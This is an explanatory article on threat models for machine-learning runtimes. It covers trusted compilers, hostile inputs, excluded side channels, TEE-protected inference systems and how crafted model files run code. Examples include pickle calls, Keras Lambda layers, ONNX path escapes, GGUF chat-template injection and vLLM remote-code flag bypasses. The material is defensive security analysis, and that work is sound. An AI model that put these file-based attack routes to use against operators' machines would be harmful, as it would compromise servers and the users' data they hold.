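# Threat Models for Machine-Learning Runtimes: Trusted Source and Compiler, Adversarial Inputs, Excluded Side Channels

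## What is an ML runtime, and what does its threat model say?

A machine-learning (ML) runtime is the software that loads a trained model and runs its operations on inputs. The term includes the libraries this software calls and the code it sends to an accelerator, a processor such as a GPU that performs many arithmetic operations at once. The model itself is mostly a large collection of numbers, called weights, that were set during training. A runtime must combine these weights with an input to produce any output, including every chatbot reply. One widely used example is vLLM, an open-source runtime for large language models that builds on PyTorch, a general machine-learning framework.

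A threat model is a statement of what a system protects, what an attacker controls and sees, and which parts the designers assume to work. Without one, "secure" has no fixed meaning. The computer scientist Lampson, in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, compares "secure" to "legal". An act may be legal in Britain and illegal in the US, and a system is likewise secure only relative to somebody's stated needs.

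A hypothetical server illustrates those needs. Its provider owns a language model, keeps the weights secret and sells access to the model. The same server handles requests from a clinic, which sends notes about its patients, and from a stranger who paid by credit card and may send any input.

### From source code to reply

The provider builds the runtime and the model code from source, which is program text written by humans or AI. Some of this text describes the model's structure, and the rest receives requests and manages memory. The provider also needs the model file, which stores the weights and often the model's graph, its configuration or even code. At start-up, as Gordic describes in *Inside vLLM*, the runtime sets up the model's structure, loads the weights, does a trial run to find out how much accelerator memory is left, and reserves that memory.

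The ML compiler turns the model's computation graph into code for particular hardware. The graph records the operations on arrays of numbers and which results feed which operations. Govedič, Zou and colleagues describe the two stages of PyTorch's compiler in *Introduction to torch.compile and How It Works with vLLM*. The first stage traces the Python code and extracts graphs from it. The second rewrites those graphs and generates kernels, small programs that run on the accelerator, often fusing several operations into one kernel to save time. vLLM uses this compiler by default and saves the results in a cache directory that later starts can load from, even on other machines. PyTorch's own benchmark suite shows average speedups of 1.8 to 2 times across more than 80 models, so an operator who turns the compiler off to have less code to trust gives up speed.

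AWS Neuron's *Compilation* describes a longer chain for Amazon's accelerator chips. The graph first passes through XLA, another ML compiler, and then a further compiler produces a separate binary for each combination of sequence length and batch size.

When the clinic's request arrives, the server splits the text into tokens (word fragments that the model handles as numbers), assigns the request an identifier and queues it. A scheduler picks the requests for the next step. The accelerator runs a forward pass, one trip through all the model's layers, and the runtime samples the next token from the resulting probabilities. The runtime repeats these steps until it meets a stop condition, then turns the tokens back into text and sends the reply.

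The stranger's request may well share that forward pass. vLLM joins all the sequences in a batch into what Gordic calls one long "super sequence". It then uses position indices and attention masks to keep each request to its own text. The masks mark which tokens may influence each other. During the pass, only correct index arithmetic separates the clinic's notes from the stranger's prompt.

Memory works in a similar way. The runtime's KV cache holds intermediate results for tokens already processed. vLLM divides this cache into blocks of 16 tokens by default, so a request of 17 tokens takes two blocks. vLLM frees the blocks when the request ends but leaves their contents in place until it needs the space. This allows prefix caching, also on by default, in which a later request that opens with the same text reuses the old blocks instead of computing them again. A wrong block number could let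 the stranger's request use 16 tokens of a patient's notes.

### What "trusted" means

In security engineering, a component is trusted if its failure can void the guarantee, whether or not the component is well made. A kernel full of mistakes is still trusted if the clinic's privacy depends on it. The compiler is trusted for the same reason, and its mistakes can be hard to notice. vLLM's debugging notes for the compile stage list "silent incorrectness" as a possible symptom, along with crashes and loud errors.

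The trusted computing base is the set of all components that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards agency, instead defines it as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. That wording can lead to too short a list for an ML runtime, because few people would think of a matrix-multiplication kernel as a protection mechanism, even though it can access both customers' data. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, observed that a model can only be as secure as the system that hosts it, and that this comes down to establishing a trusted computing base.

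The size of the trusted base depends on the claim. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a tool for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, someone who only wants to know that a theorem holds needs to trust a proof checker and nothing else in Lean. Someone who runs the verified program as a native binary must also trust the Lean compiler, the code generator, a runtime written in C++ and any outside code that the binary links in.

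Most guarantees concern confidentiality, integrity, or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can get information, which on the server includes the weights and the clinic's notes. Integrity means that nobody can change data without permission. The developers of seL4, an operating-system core with machine-checked proofs, define it the same way. Availability means that the server keeps answering legitimate requests.

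One design choice in vLLM can put both confidentiality and integrity at risk. A client can label an image or a recording with an identifier, which saves the server from computing a fingerprint of the file. According to vLLM's *Security*, the project's guide for operators, two callers who give the same identifier to different files share one cache entry. If the stranger guesses the identifier of the clinic's scan, the stranger receives output derived from that scan, which breaches confidentiality. If the stranger's file was cached first under that identifier, the server silently drops the clinic's scan and answers about the wrong picture, which is a loss of integrity. A request for too many answers can threaten availability. One request parameter sets how many separate answers the server generates, and vLLM rejects values above 16,384 by default. For public servers, the guide suggests a limit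 such as 64 or 128.

### The form of a security claim

A security claim about a runtime has the following general form: if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, then property P holds against every attacker in class C. For a system S, in symbols:

(A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) ⇒ for every attacker a in C, P(S, a)

For the two-customer server, one such claim would be that a customer who can only send requests and read the replies learns nothing about the other customer's prompts if the source contains no indexing error, the compiler preserves its meaning, and the hardware works as documented.

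The choice of C matters a great deal. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a paper on what security proofs deliver, separates three meanings of security. A system might withstand the attacks that people actually carry out over some period, all possible attacks, or all attacks feasible for someone with specified powers of computation and observation. Proofs address the third meaning, but the paper suggests that non-experts take them to mean the second.

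For AI systems, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks, sort attackers by access:

- A remote attacker can only use the service from outside.
- An attacker with privileged software access controls the operating system or similar low-level software, as a dishonest administrator would.
- Digital hardware access lets an attacker read performance counters and the like, often from another program on the same cloud machine.
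- Physical access allows memory dumps and the use of debug ports.

The stranger starts at the top of this list. A guarantee against remote attackers gives the clinic nothing against the administrator.

If one of the assumptions is false, the theorem is still true but no longer applies. Murray and van Oorschot illustrate this with rowhammer, an attack that accesses rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. In the usual formal model, a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. An attacker who uses rowhammer may therefore take over a verified system without refuting any line of its proof. A false assumption does not guarantee a breach, but the theorem no longer rules one out.

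Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, documents a case of this. AI agents had written a compression library in Lean and proved, among other things, that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. Gopinathan had another AI agent attack the library. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers (programs that feed software malformed inputs) ran it 105,823,818 times and found no memory error in the verified code. The agent did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ support code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To reserve room for n bytes, the runtime computed 24 + n in 64-bit arithmetic, which starts again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. A 156-byte archive that declared a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 therefore made the runtime reserve 23 bytes and try to read the whole declared amount into them. The theorem about compression was true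 despite this fault, which Lean (2026) fixed in its release of 14 April.

The agent also crashed the part of the library that reads archive headers. Nobody had proved anything about that part, so the crash lay outside P and did not mean that an assumption had failed. A fault in the proof checker would be more serious than either problem, because the theorem itself may then be false. Lean (2026) fixed such a fault in July. It had allowed a malicious program to trick the checker into accepting a proof of any statement, including a contradiction.

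People who work on verified systems disagree somewhat about how much comfort a list of assumptions offers. The seL4 project argues in *What the Proofs Assume* that assumptions are neither limitations nor problems, because with an exhaustive list, people need to trust only a few small pieces of a system instead of many thousands of lines of code. Its list includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. Murray and van Oorschot accept the benefit for expert evaluators but liken such lists to the fine print of an insurance policy. They report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it. In February 2018 they also counted over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project explains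 in its FAQ that the proofs don't guarantee this. How much a list helps depends largely on the reader. An evaluator with access to the machine can test the items one by one, but the clinic cannot inspect the provider's compiler and must trust the list.

### Four common assumptions

A common threat model for the execution layer treats the source and compiler as trusted. It assumes that the source does what its specification requires and that the compiler produces machine code that does what the source does. The attacker can choose every byte of the input. The model excludes side channels, which leak information through how a computation runs (its timing, memory accesses, message sizes or power draw) rather than through its intended output. The base runtime is the core execution layer without added protection against these leaks.

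These parts enter the conditional in different places. Trust in the source and the compiler belongs among the A's, and so do working hardware and a sound operating system, even when nobody writes those two down. Each added assumption weakens the claim. Letting the attacker choose any data enlarges C and strengthens the claim, since the guarantee must then hold for inputs that no tester thought of. Leaving out side channels shrinks C again, because it excludes attackers who measure timing.

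The exclusion of side channels is easy to overlook because a threat model can exclude them by never mentioning them. Murray and van Oorschot examine a proof that programs on an ARM processor cannot leak information to each other. The proof's model of an instruction covers registers, physical memory and little else. It leaves out time, so the theorem does not cover an attacker who can measure it. A stranger using the same ML server can, and a shared prefix cache responds sooner when somebody else has already sent the same opening words. The seL4 developers say that their confidentiality proof does not cover timing and that their hardware model misses some real channels. Their integrity proof does not need the assumption that the model includes every channel.

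The general-purpose programming language Go has a similar published threat model, which assumes that the local system is safe and that users understand the code they run. Functions that can reasonably expect arbitrary user input must not crash or use runaway amounts of resources. The project does not count unexpected output from garbage input as a security issue. By the same rule, an ML runtime that executes every operation correctly has met its guarantee, even if a stranger's prompt gets the model to produce dangerous advice.

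For the two-customer server the parts fall out as follows.

| Part | Who controls it | Who observes it | Place in the threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the runtime, libraries and kernels | Outside developers and the provider | The provider; everyone, where the code is open | Trusted |
| Compiler and its cache directory | Compiler developers; the provider, who picks the version and guards the cache | The provider | Trusted |
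| Model file | The provider | The provider | Secret; the provider vouches for its origin |
| Processor, accelerator, drivers, operating system | Their makers; the provider as operator | The provider | Assumed to work |
| The clinic's prompts | The clinic | The clinic and the provider | Secret from the stranger |
| The stranger's prompts | The stranger | The stranger and the provider | Attacker-chosen |
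| Shared batch and KV cache | The runtime, working on both customers' data | The provider; neither customer directly | Protected |
| Each reply | The runtime, from the weights and the prompt | The customer who asked, and the provider | Intended output |
| Timing, message sizes, memory accesses, power | Nobody directly; inputs and load shape them | Customers (timing), network onlookers (sizes), other programs on the machine, anyone beside the hardware | Excluded |

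The clinic may also turn hostile, and the same claim then has to cover protecting the stranger from the clinic. The table lists the cache directory alongside the compiler because vLLM loads the directory's contents without cryptographic checks, in formats that can include executable code. According to vLLM's *Security*, anyone who can write to that directory may be able to run their own code on the server, even if the compiler is sound.

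The provider appears in the "observes" column of every row but the last, and as operator it could also measure most of what that row lists. Banerjee and colleagues expect a customer with private data to want secrecy from the model's owner as well as from other customers. The four-part threat model doesn't offer secrecy from the owner. If its assumptions hold, the clinic's notes are safe from the stranger, but the provider can read them whether or not the assumptions hold.

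## Which assumptions do published ML systems state?

Several published systems try to keep a customer's data secret even from whoever operates the machine. They run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a computation from the machine's owner and other software on the machine. A TEE can also issue an attestation, a signed report of which code the hardware loaded. The customer can check this report and send data only if it recognises the code. Each system still has a trusted base, and the published threat models differ more than their similar wording suggests.

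### secureTF: a hostile machine with a trusted processor

*SecureTF* (Quoc, Gregor and colleagues, 2021) describes a commercial system that runs unmodified programs for TensorFlow, Google's ML framework, inside SGX enclaves, which are regions of memory that Intel processors encrypt and isolate. It assumes an attacker who controls the operating system, the network and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), and who can physically probe the memory. The processor is trusted. Denial of service is out of scope because anyone who controls the operating system can stop the program.

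secureTF doesn't mention a compiler in its threat model, but it relies on SCONE, a framework whose modified C and C++ compilers build TensorFlow for the enclave. These compilers are still trusted, and attestation wouldn't reveal a mistake in them, because the hardware reports a fingerprint of the compiled code whether or not it was compiled correctly.

Quoc and colleagues call secureTF resilient to memory-safety vulnerabilities in the ML code because it is "adaptable with" SGXBounds, a tool that adds bounds checks. Presumably, an operator who runs secureTF without SGXBounds doesn't get that resilience.

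On the hardware of the time, an enclave had about 94 MB of usable memory, and training a model on handwritten digits took roughly 14 times as long as without protection. Quoc and colleagues concluded that enclaves were practical for running models but not for training deep ones. A GPU would have helped, but no commercial GPU had a TEE, so using one would have meant assuming that the GPU and its link to the processor were secure. Quoc and colleagues describe this as weakening the threat model.

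Five years later, some of the same researchers no longer needed that assumption. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same threat model to NVIDIA's H200, a GPU with its own TEE, and to Intel's TDX, which isolates whole virtual machines. It adds an attacker absent from the older paper, a cluster administrator who can open a command line inside the protected virtual machine. The system therefore releases keys only to an application that has passed attestation, and it disables memory dumps. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the hardware's confidential mode had a throughput overhead of 62.8 percent at a batch size of 1 and 35.0 percent at 64. EnclaveX itself added almost no further overhead.

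### Graphcore ITX: a hostile host with a trusted compiler

*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes a trusted execution environment (TEE) built into the accelerator itself. Its IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX) are experimental additions to Graphcore's Intelligence Processing Unit, a chip with 1,472 small cores that each have their own memory. Code and data are readable only on the chip, and the host server handles only encrypted blocks.

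The attacker controls all of the host's system software and has physical access to the machine. The attacker can also control manufacturing and assembly once the chip's design is final. The trusted components are the chip package, the ML script with its configuration, the ML framework, and Graphcore's compiler, Poplar. The framework and Poplar are trusted "for integrity of the computation", which means that they must turn the script into a correct program. Integrity requires a trained model to match, bit for bit, the model that would have resulted with no attacker present.

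Poplar requires so much trust because it fixes the program's whole flow of data and control in advance, assigning each piece of work to a core and scheduling every transfer. On a GPU, the host's driver and runtime control execution, so users have to trust them to some extent. ITX can treat the host's runtime as hostile. If that runtime loads the wrong keys, decryption fails and the job stops, but the attacker doesn't learn or change anything.

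Confidentiality also depends on Poplar, so "for integrity" seems too narrow a description of its role. Poplar constructs the number that each encrypted block carries, which must never repeat under the same key. According to the paper, a repeat is "catastrophic" for the cipher that ITX uses, so a bug in that part of the compiler could expose the data.

#### Recompile and compare

ITX's main use is joint training by parties who distrust each other, such as a model developer and several hospitals. They can check the trusted script and its compilation as follows:

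1. Every party reads the script and the configuration.
2. Every party compiles them on its own machine and confirms that it gets the same binaries as the others. It also compares the manifest, a file that contains a fingerprint of each binary and instructions for loading it.
3. When the job starts, a security chip on the accelerator board signs an attestation that includes a fingerprint of the manifest.
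4. Each party checks the attestation, and only then releases the key to its own data.

Suppose the developer shows the hospitals a harmless script but uploads a binary that also copies patient records to an output. The binaries the hospitals compile from the script won't match it. The same comparison would expose a developer who used a doctored copy of Poplar, as long as one other party has a clean copy, so the hospitals don't need to trust whoever compiled the binary. The comparison can't expose an error in Poplar itself, because everyone's copy would make the same error and the binaries would match, so the compiler stays in the trusted base. The procedure also requires a compiler that gives identical output on different machines, and reviewers who understand the script.

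The chip is supposed to compute a fingerprint of the decrypted binary and compare it with the manifest, but Vaswani and colleagues had not implemented this step in their prototype. The hospitals therefore have to trust that the developer, who holds the key to the code, encrypted the same binary that everyone compared.

This threat model effectively excludes hostile input, because each party is trusted for the integrity of the data it supplies. That assumption may suit a group of hospitals, but not a service open to any paying customer. The paper evaluates only training and leaves running trained models to future work. On a standard set of small images, ITX increased training time by 3 percent for the largest network tested (from 1,089 to 1,123 seconds) and by 58 percent for the smallest. Nearly all of the overhead came from programming the encryption engines, a step that Vaswani and colleagues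 expect to be easy to optimise.

### EVOLVE: hostile code at run time

ITX assumes that trusted code keeps behaving as compiled. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) does not make that assumption. In its setting, a client asks a provider for an answer from a particular model and wants evidence that this model, not a smaller one, produced it. An ordinary attestation describes the code only at the moment of loading. If a crafted input later exploits a bug in the ML library, the attacker can replace weights or change the program's execution path without changing the attestation.

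Their attacker therefore controls the host and may also run code alongside the model inside the protected virtual machine. Side channels, denial of service and physical attacks are out of scope. The processor, its firmware and some standard defences, such as read-only code and protected return addresses, are trusted.

Their system, EVOLVE, adds a step to LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. This step rewrites the ML code so that two kinds of operation go through a monitor first. One is any write to memory outside the stack, the area for a function's local variables. The other is any indirect call, whose target the program works out only while it runs. The monitor sits in the virtual machine's firmware and handles a request in this way:

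1. It stores the input and authorises the code of the requested model. Library code that several models share counts as part of that model until the request ends.
2. It checks every rewritten write and call. Only the authorised code may write the output, and nothing in the ML code may change the stored input or the monitor's own records.
3. It keeps four flags, which show whether the model started, whether it finished, whether all writes followed the rules, and whether all indirect calls did.
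4. It places the input, the output and the flags in the attestation. The client should reject the answer unless all four flags are 1.

Chantasantitam and colleagues proved the monitor's basic checks correct in F\*, a language for verified programming, but did not verify the rest of the monitor. The guarantees also rely on the F\* tools, the translation from F\* to C, and the C compiler. They rely on the LLVM step too, since a write that it failed to rewrite would never reach the monitor. The step skips writes to stack variables on the ground that they can't reach the protected areas. That reasoning seems to assume that each write stays inside its variable, but an attacker who chooses the index into a stack array could write outside the array.

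EVOLVE gives evidence about where an output came from, but it doesn't guarantee that the output is right or that nothing leaked. The monitor doesn't check reads. If an indexing error in the requested model's own code copied a clinic's notes into a stranger's reply, all four flags would still be 1, because the authorised code wrote the reply.

The measured overhead varies with how often a model writes to memory. Each monitored write takes about half a microsecond. An indirect call takes 0.82 microseconds when the program contains two models and 2.93 when it contains ten. Compared with the same TDX machine without EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. In the worst case, a request took 3.73 times as long, but no request took more than 1.9 milliseconds longer. Building the program took 15 to 18 percent longer.

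These figures are weak evidence about chatbots, because the largest model tested occupied 29 MB and everything ran on the CPU. EVOLVE can't detect writes that happen on a GPU, and NVIDIA's drivers need an operating-system kernel, which the current design doesn't support. An earlier system from the same group, described in *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), does cover large language models on a GPU, with less than 11 percent overhead for common operations. It attests which model, input and output belong together, but it doesn't monitor for run-time attacks on the code between them.

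### What "side channels out of scope" leaves out

All of these systems exclude some side channels. secureTF excludes cache timing, speculative execution (work that a processor does ahead of time on a guess) and memory-access patterns. ITX excludes timing, power consumption, traffic analysis and physical probes on the chip, but Vaswani and colleagues want to protect against leaks through memory-access patterns, which secureTF excludes.

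Even in ITX, the protection stops at the edge of the chip. Each job has the whole chip to itself, so no other program can watch its memory from nearby. Every access to on-chip memory takes the same time, so the chip doesn't need caches and avoids the leaks they cause. The host can still see which parts of its own memory the chip accesses, and when. Vaswani and colleagues concede this in an appendix and argue that an observer learns little beyond the size and number of training batches. That is reasonable for training, where every step does much the same work whatever the data contain. A chatbot's work depends on the length of the prompt and the reply, so the same channel could reveal more. Exclusive use of the chip also wouldn't separate the clinic from the stranger if their requests shared a batch, because both would belong to one job.

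*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023), the conference version published a year later, no longer lists traffic analysis among the exclusions and omits the sentence that put availability out of scope. The appendix still lists the same channels as unmitigated, but someone who read only the threat model might conclude that ITX had gained protection against traffic analysis.

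*Opal* (2026) presents a private memory for personal AI assistants. It assumes a malicious host and an uncompromised enclave, which it describes as the starting point that Apple, Google and Anthropic use for their confidential AI systems. The host can log every access to storage outside the enclave, and *Opal* treats this as a main threat. It excludes leaks inside the enclave and the GPU.

*Cerium* (2025) computes directly on encrypted queries without a TEE, so the user doesn't have to trust the server's hardware or software for secrecy. Its threat model excludes leaks of information that follows from the shape of the computation, including input length, the number of generated tokens and the model's identity. It also excludes a server that deliberately returns wrong answers.

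*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) assumes that the TEE is a "secure black box" with no physical or hardware side channels, although the attacker sees all traffic between it and the GPU. In the notation of the general security claim, this adds an assumption A, whereas the other papers shrink the attacker class C. Under either approach, the user is equally exposed to a leak from inside the TEE.

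A system may still have defences against attacks that its threat model excludes. Schambach and colleagues "explicitly" exclude side channels but list mitigations against several cache and speculation attacks. In the PAL\*M paper, Chantasantitam and colleagues call such defences "orthogonal" and suggest that operators add constant-time software, whose running time doesn't depend on secrets. A customer may benefit from these measures but can't hold anyone to them, since no claim covers them.

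Threat models also differ on physical attacks. The secureTF and EnclaveX papers list memory probing among the attacks their systems withstand. EVOLVE excludes physical attacks, and its paper cites TEE.fail, which breaks TEEs with a device on the memory bus. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) also excludes TEE.fail, along with fault injection and attacks on the hardware supply chain. ITX's threat model includes some fault-injection attacks and some supply-chain attacks, but its prototype has unprotected links on the circuit board, and an attacker with physical access could read keys from them.

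*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) assumes a trusted framework and treats a hostile model file from outside as an attack on the runtime. None of the three systems in the table below includes this attack in its threat model.

| Assumption | secureTF (2021) | Graphcore ITX (2022) | EVOLVE (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | User's code and TensorFlow trusted, though not listed as such | Script, configuration and framework trusted; parties can review the script | ML code may have exploitable bugs; firmware and monitor trusted |
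| Compiler | Not mentioned, but trusted in effect | Trusted for integrity; parties can recompile and compare | F\* tools and C compiler trusted; LLVM step trusted in effect |
| Model file | Secret; encrypted outside the enclave | Secret; encrypted outside the chip | Part of the attested program; attacker may try to alter it at run time |
| Input | Secret; bounds checks available through a separate tool | Secret; each party trusted for its own data | May exploit the ML code |
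| Host | Hostile, including memory probes | Hostile, including physical access; some board links trusted in the prototype | Hostile software; physical attacks excluded |
| Side channels | Cache timing, speculation and memory-access patterns excluded; some mitigations present | Timing, power, traffic analysis and probes on the chip excluded; on-chip access patterns covered | All excluded |
| Availability | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

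## Is a model file trusted source or untrusted data?

The common threat model trusts program text and lets an attacker choose the input. A model file has traits of both program text and input. Suppose the provider of the two-customer server downloads a model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, instead of training one. The provider didn't write the file and can't review billions of weights by eye, yet the file affects what the server computes for the clinic and every other customer.

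PyTorch and TensorFlow developers treat model files as source and tell users that models are programs. TensorFlow's security guide explains that a saved graph can use operations so powerful that loading an untrusted graph amounts to running arbitrary code. Whether this is true of a particular file depends on what its format allows it to make the runtime do.

### Ways for a file to run code

Many PyTorch files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and one kind of instruction calls a function named in the file. An attacker can name a function that runs system commands, and Python will call it while loading the file. Pickle is designed to work this way, and its documentation warns against loading untrusted files.

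PyTorch's loader has a restricted mode, `weights_only`, which permits only the functions needed to rebuild weights. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6.0, calls this mode "secure to our knowledge" but notes that it has a much larger attack surface than formats that hold only numbers. The mode has failed at least twice. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, a file could run an attacker's code in this mode, according to *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes a later flaw that let a crafted file corrupt memory and potentially run code.

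TorchScript, a PyTorch format for running models without Python, stores a model as a directory of Python source files and pickle files. Both can contain malicious code that runs with the model, according to *Understanding Model Threats*, a guide by the security company Protect AI. Keras, another ML framework, lets developers put their own Python functions into a model as "Lambda layers". Its safe mode blocks these functions, but an attacker can get around it by supplying a file in the format of version 2.12 or earlier, because Keras still loads those files with its old, vulnerable code (Smith and Ingram, 2025, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*).

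A file can also do harm without containing any Python. LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite, is a format for phones and other small devices. It stores only the graph and the weights, but the graph can include operators that act on the machine. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* gives the example of WriteFile, a standard TensorFlow operator that an attacker can use to overwrite arbitrary files. If the attacker overwrites a script that the machine later runs, the machine will run the attacker's code. The company's scanner also reports any file with a custom operator, one outside the standard sets.

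Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, built complete attacks from legitimate TensorFlow functions. One attack sends a private file to a remote server. Another adds the attacker's key to those the machine accepts for login. These attacks start only when the victim uses the model, so merely loading the file in a test would not trigger them.

New models often need Python code that the runtime doesn't have yet, and a model's Hugging Face repository can supply it. vLLM is supposed to run such code only if the operator sets the `trust_remote_code` flag. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, two vLLM source files set this flag to true from version 0.10.1 until 0.18.0, even for operators who had explicitly set it to false. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* describes another bypass, in which a model's configuration pointed to a second repository and vLLM fetched and ran code from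 there without checking the flag. An operator who reviewed only the first repository might have found no code in it.

Chat templates, the short programs that arrange the turns of a conversation into the text a model expects, are easier to overlook. GGUF, the file format of the open-source runtime llama.cpp, can store one next to the weights. OSV's *llama-cpp-python vulnerable to Remote Code Execution by Server-Side Template Injection* (2026) describes a flaw, public since 2024, in a Python package built on llama.cpp. The flaw allowed a malicious template in a GGUF file to run code on the user's machine.

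### Formats that hold only numbers

Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) recommends that developers consider a safe file format before building a model, because the format can limit their choice of tools. The usual example is safetensors, which stores a short header with the name, type and shape of each array, followed by the numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a correct reader can only fill memory with numbers. Someone must still supply the model's structure, any custom layers and the code that prepares the inputs. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues therefore argue in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that sharing only the weights shifts trust to other components without removing the need for it.

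A model file that contains only data can still carry an attack if the program that reads it has a bug. The security company Intruder lists a flaw in llama.cpp's GGUF reader that is much like the overflow in Lean's runtime. The reader reserved too little memory and wrote at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of it. The developers had already fixed a similar bug in the same source file, but that fix missed some places. Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* reports ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, five of them still unpatched on 1 June 2026.

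A model file can also refer to other files. ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, lets a model keep large arrays in separate files and refer to them by path. ONNX's *External Data Security* describes how an attacker can use such a path to reach a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, such as the machine's password file. The runtime then reads the password file as if it contained weights, and a model designed to output those "weights" could reveal the contents. According to Safety's *SFTY-20260305-43507* (2026), ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running ONNX models, did not properly check that these paths stayed inside the model's directory before version 1.24.1. In onnx-ir, a related library, ONNX's path checks run only if the caller names a base directory.

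Even if the code that reads a model file has no bugs, the weights in the file may be malicious. Smith and Ingram describe a poisoned image model that recognises ordinary stop signs but classifies a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. They also cite attacks that take effect only after someone quantises the weights (stores them with fewer bits to save memory). A provider who tests the original model and deploys the quantised version could miss the problem. In both cases the runtime performs every multiplication correctly, so neither attack violates a guarantee of correct execution.

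A runtime can therefore treat a tensor-only file as untrusted data when the concern is the safety of the machine, provided that the file reader and the operators are sound. The weights still need as much trust as source code when the concern is the content of the replies, because whoever chose the weights chose the model's behaviour. A graph with file or network operators needs that level of trust to keep the machine safe as well.

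### What the frameworks tell users to trust

In August, ONNX (2026) published a security assurance case for ONNX Core, the library that reads and checks ONNX files. It goes further than the other projects' policies in the table by promising memory safety when the library parses a hostile file. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* tells users to always run untrusted models in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. vLLM's *Security Policy* refers users to PyTorch's policy for advice on models.

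| Project | What users should trust or isolate | Treatment of hostile model files |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Check who wrote the model's Python code; sandbox untrusted models; never load an untrusted file with `weights_only` off | Running an untrusted model is the user's risk |
| TensorFlow | Treat models and graphs as code; sandbox untrusted ones | Memory corruption counts as a flaw only if an attacker can exploit it through a production-grade, benign model |
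| ONNX Core | Don't run untrusted models in the reference implementation | Memory errors in parsing and checking count as flaws, and so do paths that escape the model's directory; exhausted memory or processor time does not |
| llama.cpp | Sandbox untrusted models; on untrusted networks, compare downloads with a known-good hash | Covers the core code and the GGUF tools, but not the risks of running untrusted models |
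| vLLM | Follow PyTorch's policy; trust only known plugins; let only administrators load adapters at run time | Bypasses of the remote-code flag count as flaws |

These policies can treat the same crafted file differently. If the file corrupts memory during parsing, ONNX Core's developers accept responsibility, whereas TensorFlow's do so only under the condition in the table. llama.cpp's policy is less clear because it covers the core code but excludes every topic in its advice on secure use, including running untrusted models. Its developers narrowed their definition of a vulnerability further in January 2026, although they did fix the GGUF overflow.

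A provider who reads a file safely with ONNX Core also can't rely on that guarantee when running the model in ONNX Runtime. ONNX's draft assurance case from February 2026 states that programs such as ONNX Runtime are separate projects outside its scope. Loading a file doesn't automatically run the checker either, and the checker may accept a model that violates the ONNX specification.

Sandboxes also have limits. PyTorch's policy lists containers, which separate programs that share one operating system, as an example of a secure environment. But the documentation for TorchServe, a server for PyTorch models, warns that running an untrusted model archive in a container "does not guarantee isolation". A sandbox also protects only the machine around the model, not the data the model receives, so PyTorch tells users not to give sensitive data to an untrusted model even inside a sandbox. Under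 this rule, the provider shouldn't run the clinic's notes through a model from an unknown developer, however well the provider isolates the server.

### Detecting hostile files by their behaviour

Scanners usually look for known patterns in a file before anyone opens it, so they struggle with new attacks. When a flaw in Keras's supposedly safe format became public in early 2025, one scanner company added a rule for it, but other scanners on Hugging Face still missed examples of it weeks later. In December 2025, The Hacker News reported three critical flaws in Picklescan, a scanner for pickle files, that let malicious models pass its checks.

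Digregorio and colleagues took a different approach in June 2026, assuming an attacker who crafts a model file and uploads it to a public site or sends it directly to the victim. The file may misuse legitimate functions of the trusted framework. The attacker wants control of the machine, so poisoned weights that only produce wrong answers are out of scope.

Their method relies on how little a model normally needs from the operating system. Text editors and web browsers do very different things with files and networks, but two Keras models make much the same requests when Keras loads them. A model that contacts a remote server while loading from a local file is therefore suspicious, whatever trick the attacker used. Their tool, RE-MOAT, works as follows:

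1. It imports the framework and finishes the usual set-up, so that this activity doesn't appear in the record.
2. It sends a signal to start tracing, calls the framework to load or run the model, and sends another signal to stop.
3. During this window, it intercepts every system call, which is a request from a program to the operating system, and translates it into an action such as "read this file" or "start a process".
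4. It compares each action with a list of permitted actions for that framework and phase, and reports anything else.

The lists came from 600 generated harmless models and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and an analyst checked each new entry by hand. Each list has only 4 to 21 entries. The design also covers training, but the tests covered only loading and inference (running the model on inputs).

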